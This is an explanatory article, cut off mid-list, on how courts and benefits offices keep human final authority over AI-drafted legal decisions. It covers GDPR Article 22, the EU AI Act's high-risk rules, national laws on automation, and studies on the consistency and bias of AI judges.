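# Human final authority over AI-assisted legal and administrative decisions

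## What the tools do and what final authority means

Courts and public authorities decide individual cases by applying law to facts. For example, a judge rules on a claim for damages, and a benefits officer decides whether someone qualifies for a payment or must repay one. Software built on large language models (AI systems that produce text) now does part of this work. Some judges use it to summarise filings and draft rulings, and some benefits staff use it to look up policy and process documents.

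A person has *final authority* over an AI-assisted decision when they have both the legal power and the practical ability to settle the case, including by rejecting the tool's output. The law grants the power, but an official who has it can easily lack the time, skill, information or position in the office needed to use it.

### The steps of a legal decision

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a guide for the officials who decide benefit claims. In its chapter on principles, *ADM A1*, DWP instructs them to consider the evidence, establish the facts and apply the law to those facts. They can accept a fact if it is more likely than not to be true. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) divides a civil trial into more steps: the court identifies what the parties dispute, finds the facts, evaluates them legally, writes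 its reasons and writes the judgment. German law students practise a sequence that they repeat for each issue in a case. According to *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), they name the issue, set out what the legal rule requires, test the facts against each requirement and state the result.

Together, these accounts describe six steps: establish the facts, find the law, interpret it, apply it, choose the outcome, and give reasons. Decision-makers do not work through them strictly in order, because the law determines which facts matter. For example, an officer has no reason to ask who made a mistake until they have found the rule on official mistakes.

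The following case and its rules are invented to illustrate the steps. In May 2026 a benefits officer must decide whether a claimant has to repay an overpayment from May 2022. The authority used to have six years to recover an overpayment. On 1 April 2026 an amendment cut that to three years, but a transitional clause (a provision for the changeover from old law to new) keeps the six-year limit for overpayments made before that date. Overpayments caused by "official error" are exempt from recovery if the claimant could not reasonably have known about them, and a separate section defines official error. The officer may also waive repayment for hardship.

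| Step | What the officer has to settle |
|---|---|
| Establish the facts | When did the overpayment happen, who caused it, what could the claimant have noticed, and what would repayment do to the household? |
| Find the law | Where are the time limit, the transitional clause, the exemption, the definition and the power to waive? |
| Interpret it | Does "official error" cover a mistake of this kind? |
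| Apply it | Is the authority in time, and does the exemption protect this claimant? |
| Choose the outcome | If the money is recoverable, should the officer waive repayment? |
| Give reasons | Which facts and which provisions led to the result? |

Four years have passed, so the authority is too late if the limit is three years but has until May 2028 if it is six. Under the transitional clause, the six-year limit applies, so an officer who reads only today's wording of the time limit gets the wrong answer. The *applicable version* of a provision is the wording that governs a case, given its dates and any transitional rule.

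Real benefits law works in much the same way. Under *The Housing Benefit Regulations 2006*, a British authority can recover any overpayment unless it arose from official error and the recipient could not reasonably have been expected to realise at the time that they were being overpaid. A mistake that the claimant caused or materially contributed to does not count as official error. Regulation 99 defines "overpayment" and regulation 100 contains the recovery rule. The tribunal in *Capital Housing Association Limited v London Borough of Ealing & Anor* had to consider the two together.

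Under Social Security Scotland's *Principles of decision making*, a decision is unreasonable if its reasoning rests on a misunderstanding of the rules, even if someone applying them correctly could reach the same result. So a decision that adopts mistaken reasoning of this kind from a draft is unreasonable even if its conclusion is right.

### Kinds of legal text, and where choice comes in

A *statute*, or act, is a law that a parliament passes. In Britain, a *regulation* contains more detailed rules that a minister or another body makes under a power in a statute. In European Union law, a regulation is legislation that binds directly in every member state. Courts add case law when they interpret statutes or regulations. *Official guidance* is an authority's explanation of this law to its staff. Social Security Scotland's *Principles of Decision Making for Adult Disability Payment* lists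 an act of 2018 and regulations of 2022 among its sources, and describes the guidance as a way to explain those rules and apply them to a case.

Guidance can bind staff in practice, and the DWP tells its officials that they must follow it. But no official statement changes the law. In one of the DWP's examples, a claimant rings a local office, hears that his benefit will cover a larger mortgage, and takes out the loan. The deciding official must follow the legislation and refuse to cover the larger mortgage. Like the advice given by telephone, an AI tool's summary of the law cannot override the legislation.

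In a *rule-bound decision*, the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known. The time limit in the invented case is an example, because the dates determine the right answer. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) defines *discretion* as latitude to choose the most appropriate decision "from among several legally admissible decisions". Waiver for hardship is discretionary, since granting it and refusing it to the same family might both be lawful. Under the recommendation, authorities should apply any guidelines consistently while still taking account of each case's particular circumstances, which rules out deciding waivers by income band alone.

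The exemption for official error is harder to classify. It requires judgement, because two careful officers could disagree about what the claimant ought to have noticed, but it gives the officer no discretion. If the claimant could not reasonably have known, the exemption applies, and the officer may not recover the money even if the budget is tight.

### Which steps the tools perform

Software now produces output for all six steps, though few offices use it for every step. Fact-finding is the least discussed. Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a vendor's press release, describes a chatbot that gathers information from people claiming unemployment benefit and writes summaries and timelines for the official on the case. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*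 reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, has a tool build the chronology of a case from the court filings, which used to take his clerks between half an hour and an hour.

A Los Angeles judge in Wu's article uses a tool named Learned Hand to find the controlling authorities in California, the sources that bind the court. ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* describes a similar aid for benefits offices, a chatbot that answers policy questions with citations. The article reports that the chatbot improved the accuracy of decisions by about 40 percent in a pilot with 125 caseworkers, but that figure is hard to interpret without the starting level. *England: Judges to test AI assistants* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice plans to test AI assistants in England's criminal courts for legal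 research, analysis of case material and spotting cases that are ready for trial.

The AI tool Learned Hand also helps judges with interpretation, outcomes and reasons. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reports that half a dozen civil judges can use it to condense hundreds of pages of motions and to draft tentative rulings in a style modeled on samples of the judge's own writing. Its maker says it tests the tool for accuracy, but it had published no results when CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) was published.

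Zubaer and colleagues gave 32 language models 81 practice cases in public law from a German examination course and asked for complete legal opinions. Three of the models also graded every opinion, including their own, from 0 to 100 against the course's solution. Correcting for their leniency towards their own work took less than three points off any model's score and did not change the ranking. Claude Opus 5 averaged 76, Gemini 3.7 Flash 67 and the third-placed model 44. The median was 30. These scores measure closeness to the reference solution, not the share of cases decided correctly. The cases also came with their facts stated, so the scores do not measure the first step, establishing the facts. Within those limits, the best models can write a respectable opinion from the facts alone, with no law supplied.

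AI use is already common among decision-makers. Wu cites a Northwestern University survey of 112 US federal judges in which more than 60 percent had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work and about 22 percent used one daily or weekly. If a person has final authority, it must therefore cover steps that a machine has also performed, rather than some remaining step that software cannot attempt.

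### How a retrieval tool works

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which is stored in its numerical parameters. Johnston, in *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, explains that this "parametric memory" does not let a model cite specific sources reliably, and that retraining is too expensive to keep up with every amendment to the law. A *retrieval tool* searches a store of legal texts and passes what it finds to the model, which then writes the answer. Researchers at Facebook first described this method, called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, in 2020, using Wikipedia as the store.

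The system that Zubaer and colleagues built for some of their German cases shows the five stages:

1. **Store.** The team collected 106,354 provisions of federal law and 7,008 of Bavarian law, from copies made in February and August 2026. Whatever the store lacks, the search cannot find.
2. **Split.** They cut the statutes at the borders between numbered paragraphs and attached the name of the law and the paragraph number to each piece, so that a search could match those as well.
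3. **Search.** A language model rewrote each case as three to five short legal concepts or questions. Two searches then ran for each: one matched words, the other compared numerical representations of meaning, so that a passage could match without sharing the question's vocabulary. A formula merged the resulting rankings.
4. **Pass on.** The ten highest-ranked passages went to the model that would write the opinion. It saw nothing of the rest.
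5. **Write.** The model composed the opinion from the case facts, the ten passages and its own memory.

The merging formula, reciprocal rank fusion, gives a passage at rank *r* in a list 1/(60 + *r*) points, and the system adds up each passage's points across lists. A passage that both searches rank moderately high therefore scores better than one that only a single search finds, even if that search ranks it first. For example, a passage that comes tenth in both searches scores 1/70 + 1/70, or about 0.029, while one that comes first in one search and does not appear in the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The system applies the formula again to merge the results for the different questions.

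In the last stage, a retrieval tool can draw on the model's training as well as the text it has retrieved. Zubaer and colleagues told the writing model that its selection of passages was incomplete, and that it should cite the applicable provisions whether or not their text was included. A citation in the finished opinion could therefore come from the model's training. Ishihara and colleagues want courts to be able to trace every statement to an admissible source. They treat this mixture as a problem because retrieved text and material from training may compete, and they would count an answer from training as inappropriate.

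Better retrieval also helped only slightly. When Zubaer and colleagues gave seven models the provisions cited in the reference solution that were in the store, scores rose by two to six points. Even with those provisions, most of the models still fell far short of writing a good opinion.

Newer designs can search more than once. In *AI-Voyager* (2026), a system for questions about the rules that govern AI, the model checks after a search whether the evidence answers the question. If it does not, the model writes a narrower query for what is missing. This suits law, where one provision often depends on another. In the invented case, a first search might find the exemption and a second the definition of official error. The drawback is that software now also determines when the research is complete, and a tool that stops before it reaches the transitional clause could produce a fluent draft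 with the wrong time limit.

### Checking, deciding and answering for the decision

People around such a tool can do three different jobs. *Checking* an output means comparing it with the evidence and the legal texts and reporting any errors. *Deciding* means using legal power to settle the case. *Answering for* a decision means having to explain and defend it, and facing the consequences if it was wrong. In the invented case, a colleague might check that the draft applies the right time limit, but the officer, not the colleague, has the power to waive the debt.

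The person accountable for a decision may not be the one who made it. British law gives decisions on benefit claims to the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, who makes almost none of them personally. The DWP's guide explains that under the *Carltona* principle, from a 1943 Court of Appeal judgment, suitably trained officials decide on the minister's behalf while the minister stays accountable to Parliament.

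The usual terms don't clearly separate these jobs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the standard labels. A human *in* the loop approves each decision, one *on* the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the first two with a causal test. A person is a "gate" if the process yields no decision without their act, and a "switch" if it runs by default and they can stop or change it. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even when it has become routine, but the person signing may not be exercising any judgement, and Baum and Laux deny that someone who rubber-stamps every case is overseeing anything. One official may well be both gate and switch. Baum and Laux regard this as a risk because the official then supervises a process they are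 part of, and they suggest adding a structurally independent reviewer at another level.

Public assurances that AI won't replace staff often don't specify what the staff will do. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say AI will not replace the people who process claims, while a member of Congress says some of those employees report incorrect information from the technology (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). The staff who stay could be deciding claims or mainly catching the software's mistakes.

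The order of drafting and deciding matters. Judges in the Los Angeles pilot must review and edit a draft before they adopt it, so they check the draft and decide at the same time. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, objected in the Los Angeles Times that a tentative ruling written before the judge has taken a position "greatly influences" what that position will be. He said the same of drafts by human clerks. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues more generally that an operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shifts their attention and confidence, and so shapes their judgment. In areas of law he knows well, Rodriguez sometimes reaches his judgment first and then has the software draft the ruling.

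Software can also narrow the choice directly. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people overseeing a safety-critical task had help from a simulated AI that was always right. Some could pick any of six actions. For others, the screen greyed out the actions the AI classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. A participant with one available action is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, since nothing happens without the click, but has nothing to decide. *Don't blame me* describes a dilemma in which such limits may make the outcome safer while undermining the moral responsibility that was the reason for having a human there. A benefits office could create the same situation by accident, with a screen that offers "recover" and "exempt" but no way to record a waiver. The officer would still have the legal discretion to grant a waiver but would be unable to use it.

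*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists what an overseer needs for real oversight of an AI system. Overseers must know that they may override the system, and have trained on cases where it is known to be wrong. They need to see its confidence, its limits and the factors behind its output when they decide. Overriding must not damage their careers, as it might where managers measure throughput. Someone should also review the cases in which they agreed with the system, as well as their overrides, because only the agreements can reveal that an officer has stopped reading the drafts.

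## Which decisions the law reserves for a person

Few laws say outright that a person must decide a given case. Most attach duties to a type of tool or a type of decision, so an office that wants to use AI has to work out whether its plan fits the legal description. Four questions cover most of the rules:

1. Does the software in effect make the decision, even if a person acts on it afterwards?
2. What did the tool's maker intend it to do, and for whom?
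3. Does the law leave the decision-maker a choice among outcomes?
4. How serious is the decision for the person concerned?

The European Union's data protection law uses the first question, and its AI Act uses the second. German and Korean administrative law use the third, and the Canadian and US governments use the fourth, so the same tool can be covered by one rule but not another.

### Does the software make the decision?

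Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, divides the rule into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or significantly affect the person. An order to repay a benefit clearly has legal effects, so a benefits office mainly has to check the first two conditions.

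The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. It estimates how likely a person is to meet their payment commitments by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

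The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which was hearing her complaint, thought this argument would leave a gap in her protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know the logic. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

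The CJEU held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The law firm Michalsons reports that the ruling covers a score on which a third party "draws strongly" to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judgment as saying that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The score fell under Article 22 despite human involvement at the bank. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the CJEU also treated the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

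The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A public authority will usually need an authorising law, and that law must contain safeguards for the people affected. If the decision uses health data, as many disability decisions do, Article 22 requires either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards.

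SCHUFA concerned a credit score, and it is uncertain how far the ruling extends to a tool that drafts legal decisions. Hamburg's data protection commissioner read the judgment broadly the day it was issued. DataGuidance reports the commissioner as saying that computer-generated suggestions could themselves count as decisions if they play a significant role in the decision-making. Under that interpretation, a draft that reads "recover the overpayment" could be the decision, even if an officer signs it.

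The ruling could reasonably be read more narrowly. The gap in OQ's protection arose because one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. An authority that runs its own drafting tool has no separate company to blame and must answer for the result anyway. But the ruling's practical point also applies inside a single office, because if officers follow the tool almost every time, the person affected is in much the same position as OQ was.

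The phrase "draws strongly" sets no numerical threshold, and a high rate of agreement with a tool is ambiguous evidence of whether officers are deciding for themselves. Suppose a tool proposes the right outcome in 95 of 100 cases. An officer who checks every proposal and catches every error will accept 95, while one who checks nothing will accept all 100. Both follow the tool "in almost all cases", but only the first is deciding. To defend its process under Article 22, an office would need evidence of what its officers examined as well as how often they agreed with the tool.

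### What did the maker intend the tool to do?

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classifies AI tools first by their purpose. A *high-risk system* is one in a category for which the act requires human oversight and other safeguards. Annex III lists these categories for stand-alone software, and two are most relevant here. Point 8(a) covers tools that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Point 5(a) covers tools that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits and services.

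The act's clearest statement about human authority is in its preamble. Under *Recital 61*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, AI may support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duty. The binding duties apply because the tool is classified as high-risk, and they include the Article 14 requirement that people be able to oversee the system effectively.

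Adding a human reviewer does not remove a tool from the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also remove them from the category. This is almost the reverse of Article 22, under which genuine human involvement can take a decision outside the rule.

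#### Courts

For courts, the main distinction is between finding legal texts and working out what they mean for a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of worked examples for the act, places a tool that searches by keyword or general area of law outside point 8(a), treating it as a search engine. A tool that analyses the facts, identifies relevant laws and precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk, and no exception is available.

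A tool that drafts judgments from the case file is also high-risk. So is one that drafts small-claims orders from structured data and templates, even though the sums involved are small. Learned Hand, a tool that drafts tentative rulings for judges in Los Angeles, would very probably be high-risk if its maker sold it to courts in the EU. A tool that arranges documented events into a chronology is not high-risk, provided that it does not evaluate the material or draw conclusions from it. The software that Judge Rodriguez uses in Texas to build chronologies may be of this kind.

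A retrieval tool may or may not be high-risk, depending on its use. A court version of the system that Zubaer and colleagues built would be high-risk, because it goes from the facts of a case to a legal opinion. But a judge could also use the same chat window to ask for the statute on limitation periods, which looks like a search. Classification follows the intended purpose, so the maker's description of the product matters more than any single query a judge types.

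The status of general-purpose chatbots is therefore unclear, since their makers do not sell them specifically for judging. Article 25 of the act partly addresses this by placing the duties of a provider on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A provider, in the act's terms, is the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. A court that configures a general chatbot to draft its judgments could fall under this rule. It is less clear whether a judge who pastes a case file into a chatbot has changed its intended purpose.

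Point 8(a) also does not cover software that lawyers use to prepare a party's case, because lawyers do not act for the court. It does cover software used by an expert whom the court has instructed, if the expert's task is to help the judge decide. It does not cover software used by administrative bodies that make decisions resembling a court's, such as competition authorities. If someone challenges such a decision in court, it may cover the judge's own tools.

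#### Benefits offices

Benefits offices come under point 5(a) instead. Recital 58, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems*, refers to tools for determining whether authorities should grant, deny, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. "Reclaim" covers overpayment cases like the invented one above.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* classifies a chatbot as high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular application for care benefits. The handler remains responsible for the decision, but the chatbot is high-risk because its answers materially influence that decision. A chatbot that only supplies recorded facts, such as the applicant's age, qualifies for an exception if the handler reviews them.

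Annex III is a closed list and does not cover many administrative decisions. It has entries for education, employment, policing, migration and several other fields, but none for building permits as such. A tool that drafts refusals of building permits could therefore fall outside the high-risk category, even though it applies law to facts in the same way as a benefits tool.

#### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

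A tool on the Annex III list can still avoid the high-risk label if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. Article 6(3) sets out four ways to qualify:

- **It performs a narrow procedural task.** Sorting incoming claims by type is an example. If the tool also recommends whether a claim is admissible, it no longer qualifies.
- **It improves finished human work.** A tool may polish the style of a judge's draft, or compare the draft with the file and list factual questions that the judge has not addressed. It may not suggest the answers.
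- **It detects patterns in past decisions.** An authority may look for inconsistencies among completed eligibility checks, as long as the tool does not replace or influence those assessments without proper human review.
- **It prepares for an assessment.** Indexing and translating documents are examples.

None of these helps if the tool performs profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. A benefits tool that scores claimants for likely fraud is therefore always high-risk. Providers also cannot avoid high-risk status by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. If one module groups similar cases, another finds past rulings and a third suggests text for the new judgment, the European Commission would assess them together.

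The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies and must document that assessment before putting the tool on the market, so an office can reasonably ask to see the document before buying.

The Commission's example of the fourth exception is a tool that gives an official references to the relevant provisions and guidelines without evaluating the case. The Commission considers that such references do not materially influence the decision, which is questionable. In the invented case, a list that included the new three-year limit but omitted the transitional clause would probably lead the officer to the wrong result. The exception reflects how far the tool goes towards a conclusion and gives little weight to the harm an incomplete list can do.

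The treatment of summaries is also uneven. A tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision is exempt if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves, but a tool that picks out the key arguments from a court transcript may be high-risk. The difference makes some sense if the case handler does review the reports, though one who had time to do that for every case would have less need of the summary.

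These examples could still change, because the guidelines the Commission published on 19 May 2026 are a draft. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a page by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, even the final version will not be binding, because only the CJEU can give a binding interpretation of the act.

#### When the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July 2026, and it came into force three days later, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the same starting date for the duties. The EU's legislators postponed them partly because the technical standards for high-risk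 systems were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory arrangements.

A system already in use on the starting date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits tool that an authority installed in 2026 and never redesigned could therefore run for almost four years before the duties applied, though Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to it.

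### Does the law leave a choice?

Germany and South Korea exclude discretionary administrative decisions from full automation, a limit that neither EU law contains. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act permits a fully automated administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case) only if legislation allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". This margin is the limited room that German courts leave an authority when it applies certain open-ended concepts, such as in grading an examination. Article 20 of South Korea's General Act on Public Administration also requires a statute that permits full automation, and it excludes discretionary decisions. It expressly includes systems that use AI.

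In the invented overpayment case, both rules would let a legislature automate the decision on the time limit, because the dates determine the answer. Neither would let software alone decide whether to waive the debt for hardship. If the authority must consider a waiver before it demands the money, the whole repayment order therefore can't be left to software, even if the software calculates the time limit correctly.

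The exemption for official error is a harder case because it calls for judgement but involves no discretion. The Korean exclusion covers discretion, so it would not obviously apply. The German exclusion would apply only if the courts recognised a margin of assessment, but they usually review an authority's reading of open-ended terms in full. A test based on discretion can therefore allow a decision to be automated even if it requires a good deal of human judgement.

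German benefits decisions follow a separate rule, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code, which permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to deal with the individual case. The authority must also take account of relevant facts that the claimant reports and the automatic process would miss. This may suit benefits better, because a case can need an official when the claimant's circumstances are unusual, even if the legal rule is rigid.

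Both countries' rules on full automation barely address AI drafts. If an official makes the decision, the act is not fully automated, no matter how much of it the software wrote. Other law, including Article 22 in Germany's case, governs whether the official's involvement was real.

### How serious is the decision, and what did the person contribute?

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR treat a decision as solely automated if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in it. In practice, meaningful involvement has to mean review by someone who has, and uses, the competence, information, time and power to change the outcome. The act does not specify most of this, but it does require consideration of how far profiling produced the decision.

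For most significant decisions, the UK no longer prohibits full automation and instead requires safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. So for many decisions, the first decision can be fully automated, and UK data protection law guarantees human intervention afterwards, on request. SCHUFA does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account.

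Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before using a system, which places it on one of four levels according to the harm it could do. The directive covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. At levels I and II, where the effects are likely to be reversible and short-lived, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a person must make the final decision. The directive binds departments as government policy, but it is not a statute and does not govern the courts.

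US federal rules for agencies' use of AI also depend on the consequences of the decision. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, a use of AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. The memorandum contains no general rule that a person must make the final decision.

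Federal judges have softer, interim guidance, which the judiciary's administrative office circulated in July 2025. It permits the use of AI but cautions against delegating core judicial functions to it, including deciding cases. It also recommends particular care with novel legal questions and independent verification of AI output. Individual courts set their own policies. The guidance is close in substance to the EU's recital 61, but no list of high-risk tools accompanies it.

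| Rule | What triggers the duty | What the human must do | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which others draw strongly | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception with safeguards applies | Yes |
| EU: AI Act | The tool's intended purpose, such as helping judges apply the law | Oversee the system | Yes, for Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 |
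| Germany: section 35a | Full automation of an administrative act | Decide if there is discretion or a margin of assessment, or if no legislation permits automation | Yes |
| South Korea: Article 20 | Full automation of an administrative decision | Decide if there is discretion, or if no statute permits automation | Yes |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene when the person affected requests it | Yes |
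| Canada: federal directive | Software that makes or assists an administrative decision | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | Yes, on federal departments |
| US agencies: M-25-21 | AI output as a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Oversee the system and be able to intervene | Yes, on agencies, with waivers |
| US judges: interim guidance | Use of AI in court work | Verify the output and keep the deciding of cases | No |

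### Four tools, and where the tests disagree

Four sample tools show how much the choice of test matters. The first is a keyword search that a judge uses to find statutes. The second reads a case file, selects the relevant law and suggests how it applies, but the judge studies the sources and reaches an independent view. The third is a language model that recommends whether to reclaim a benefit, and officers accept its recommendation almost every time. The fourth is a simple program that compares dates and sends repayment orders with no official involved. Its programmers wrote every rule by hand.

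| Tool | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act | German and Korean test of discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search for a judge | Does not apply | Not high-risk | Does not apply |
| Legal analysis for a judge who decides independently | Probably does not apply | High-risk | Does not apply |
| Recommendations that officers nearly always accept | May apply, by analogy with SCHUFA | High-risk | Does not apply if an official formally decides |
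| Automatic repayment orders | Applies, so a law must authorise them | Probably not an AI system at all | Bars them if the order includes a choice about waiver |

The two EU laws apply differently to the second and fourth tools. The judge's research tool is high-risk under the AI Act however carefully the judge works, because its purpose is to help apply the law. Article 22 probably does not apply to it, since the judge makes the decision. Article 22 does apply to the repayment program, which has no human involvement. But the AI Act's definition of an AI system excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If the program works this way, the act's safeguards would not apply to it, even though it is the only tool in the table that decides alone.

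The national systems differ most over the third tool. An official's signature takes it outside the German and Korean rules on full automation. In the UK, the outcome would depend on whether the officers' involvement was meaningful. A Canadian federal department would have to assess the tool even if its officers checked every recommendation, because the directive also covers tools that assist officials. A US federal agency would have to consider whether the recommendation was a principal basis for the decision. In the EU, the provider could not avoid the high-risk label by citing the officers' role, and the authority could not safely rely on their signatures under Article 22.

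An office can also change its position under one test but not another. For example, the authority might respond to Article 22 by having an officer approve each repayment order from the fourth tool. If the officer examines the case and can grant a waiver, the order is no longer solely automated, and the German and Korean objection about discretion no longer applies. If the officer only clicks "approve", the order may satisfy the wording of the rules on full automation, but it would remain open to challenge under Article 22 and fail the UK's test of meaningful involvement.

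## Choosing what to reserve where the law permits automation

These rules often leave an authority a choice, as UK law does for most significant decisions and Canada's directive does at its two lower levels. The authority must then decide which steps its officials should keep. A repayment case has several parts, and the arguments about automation are stronger for some parts than for others, though much of the debate is about whether machines should take over whole cases.

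### Speed and equal treatment

Delay harms people even when the eventual decision is right. Britain had a record 104,400 asylum appeals waiting, nearly double the number a year earlier, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. The article also reports that Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls (the head of civil justice in England and Wales), suggested people might come to prefer justice from machines because it would be far quicker and cheaper. A compulsory human step in every case also takes officials away from the cases that need them most. But a fast wrong decision can waste more time than it saves, because the claimant has to appeal and someone has to redo the work.

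The second argument for automation is that people in the same position should get the same result, and human decision-makers often treat them differently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) modelled individual judges' decisions and tested the models on other judges' cases. It found that most of the judges were not consistent with one another, although differences in caseload could explain part of the gap. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* avoids that problem because it compares sentences for the same two fictional crimes. Sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude varied significantly less than those from 123 retired judges.

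Human decisions may also depend on factors unrelated to the case. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a 2011 study in which the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily during a session and rebounded after the judges' meal breaks. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come last, so the breaks may explain less than they first seemed to.

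Consistent answers from one model are not necessarily the right ones. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested whether AI models would recommend breaking a contract when a better deal comes along and damages would fully compensate the other side. GPT-5 recommended a breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time. An office that bought any one of these models would treat people more evenly than a mixed group of officers would, but its choice of supplier would decide a question of legal policy, perhaps without anyone noticing.

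A consistent tool can also consistently favour one side. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared the answers of chatbots and people to questions about what is legally reasonable. The chatbots' answers varied less and tended to be more favourable to government and corporations. They also occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. In the invented overpayment case, the exemption for official error depends on what the claimant could reasonably have known, and the authority is the other party. A tool that favoured the authority would cost claimants money in case after case, whereas a hundred officers would not all lean the same way.

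### The Judge AI experiments

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago produced the best-known evidence that models apply clear rules more consistently than judges. They repeated two experiments that other researchers had designed for US federal judges.

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the case materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, as was also true of law students. Sympathy, but not precedent, affected the professional judges' decisions.

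In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and telling it outright to consider sympathy. Even the responses that mentioned the sympathetic facts dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The second experiment used a more ordinary dispute. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges to decide a fictitious car accident case. The judges had to choose between the law of Kansas and the law of Nebraska. The accident had happened in one of these states, and both parties lived in the other. The researchers varied three things:

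- **The court.** A judge sitting in Wyoming had to apply a fixed rule, under which the law of the place of the accident governs. A judge in South Dakota had to apply a flexible standard and choose the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the parties' home state.
- **The states.** The accident happened in Kansas and the parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
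- **Sympathy.** The papers made either the plaintiff or the defendant more likeable.

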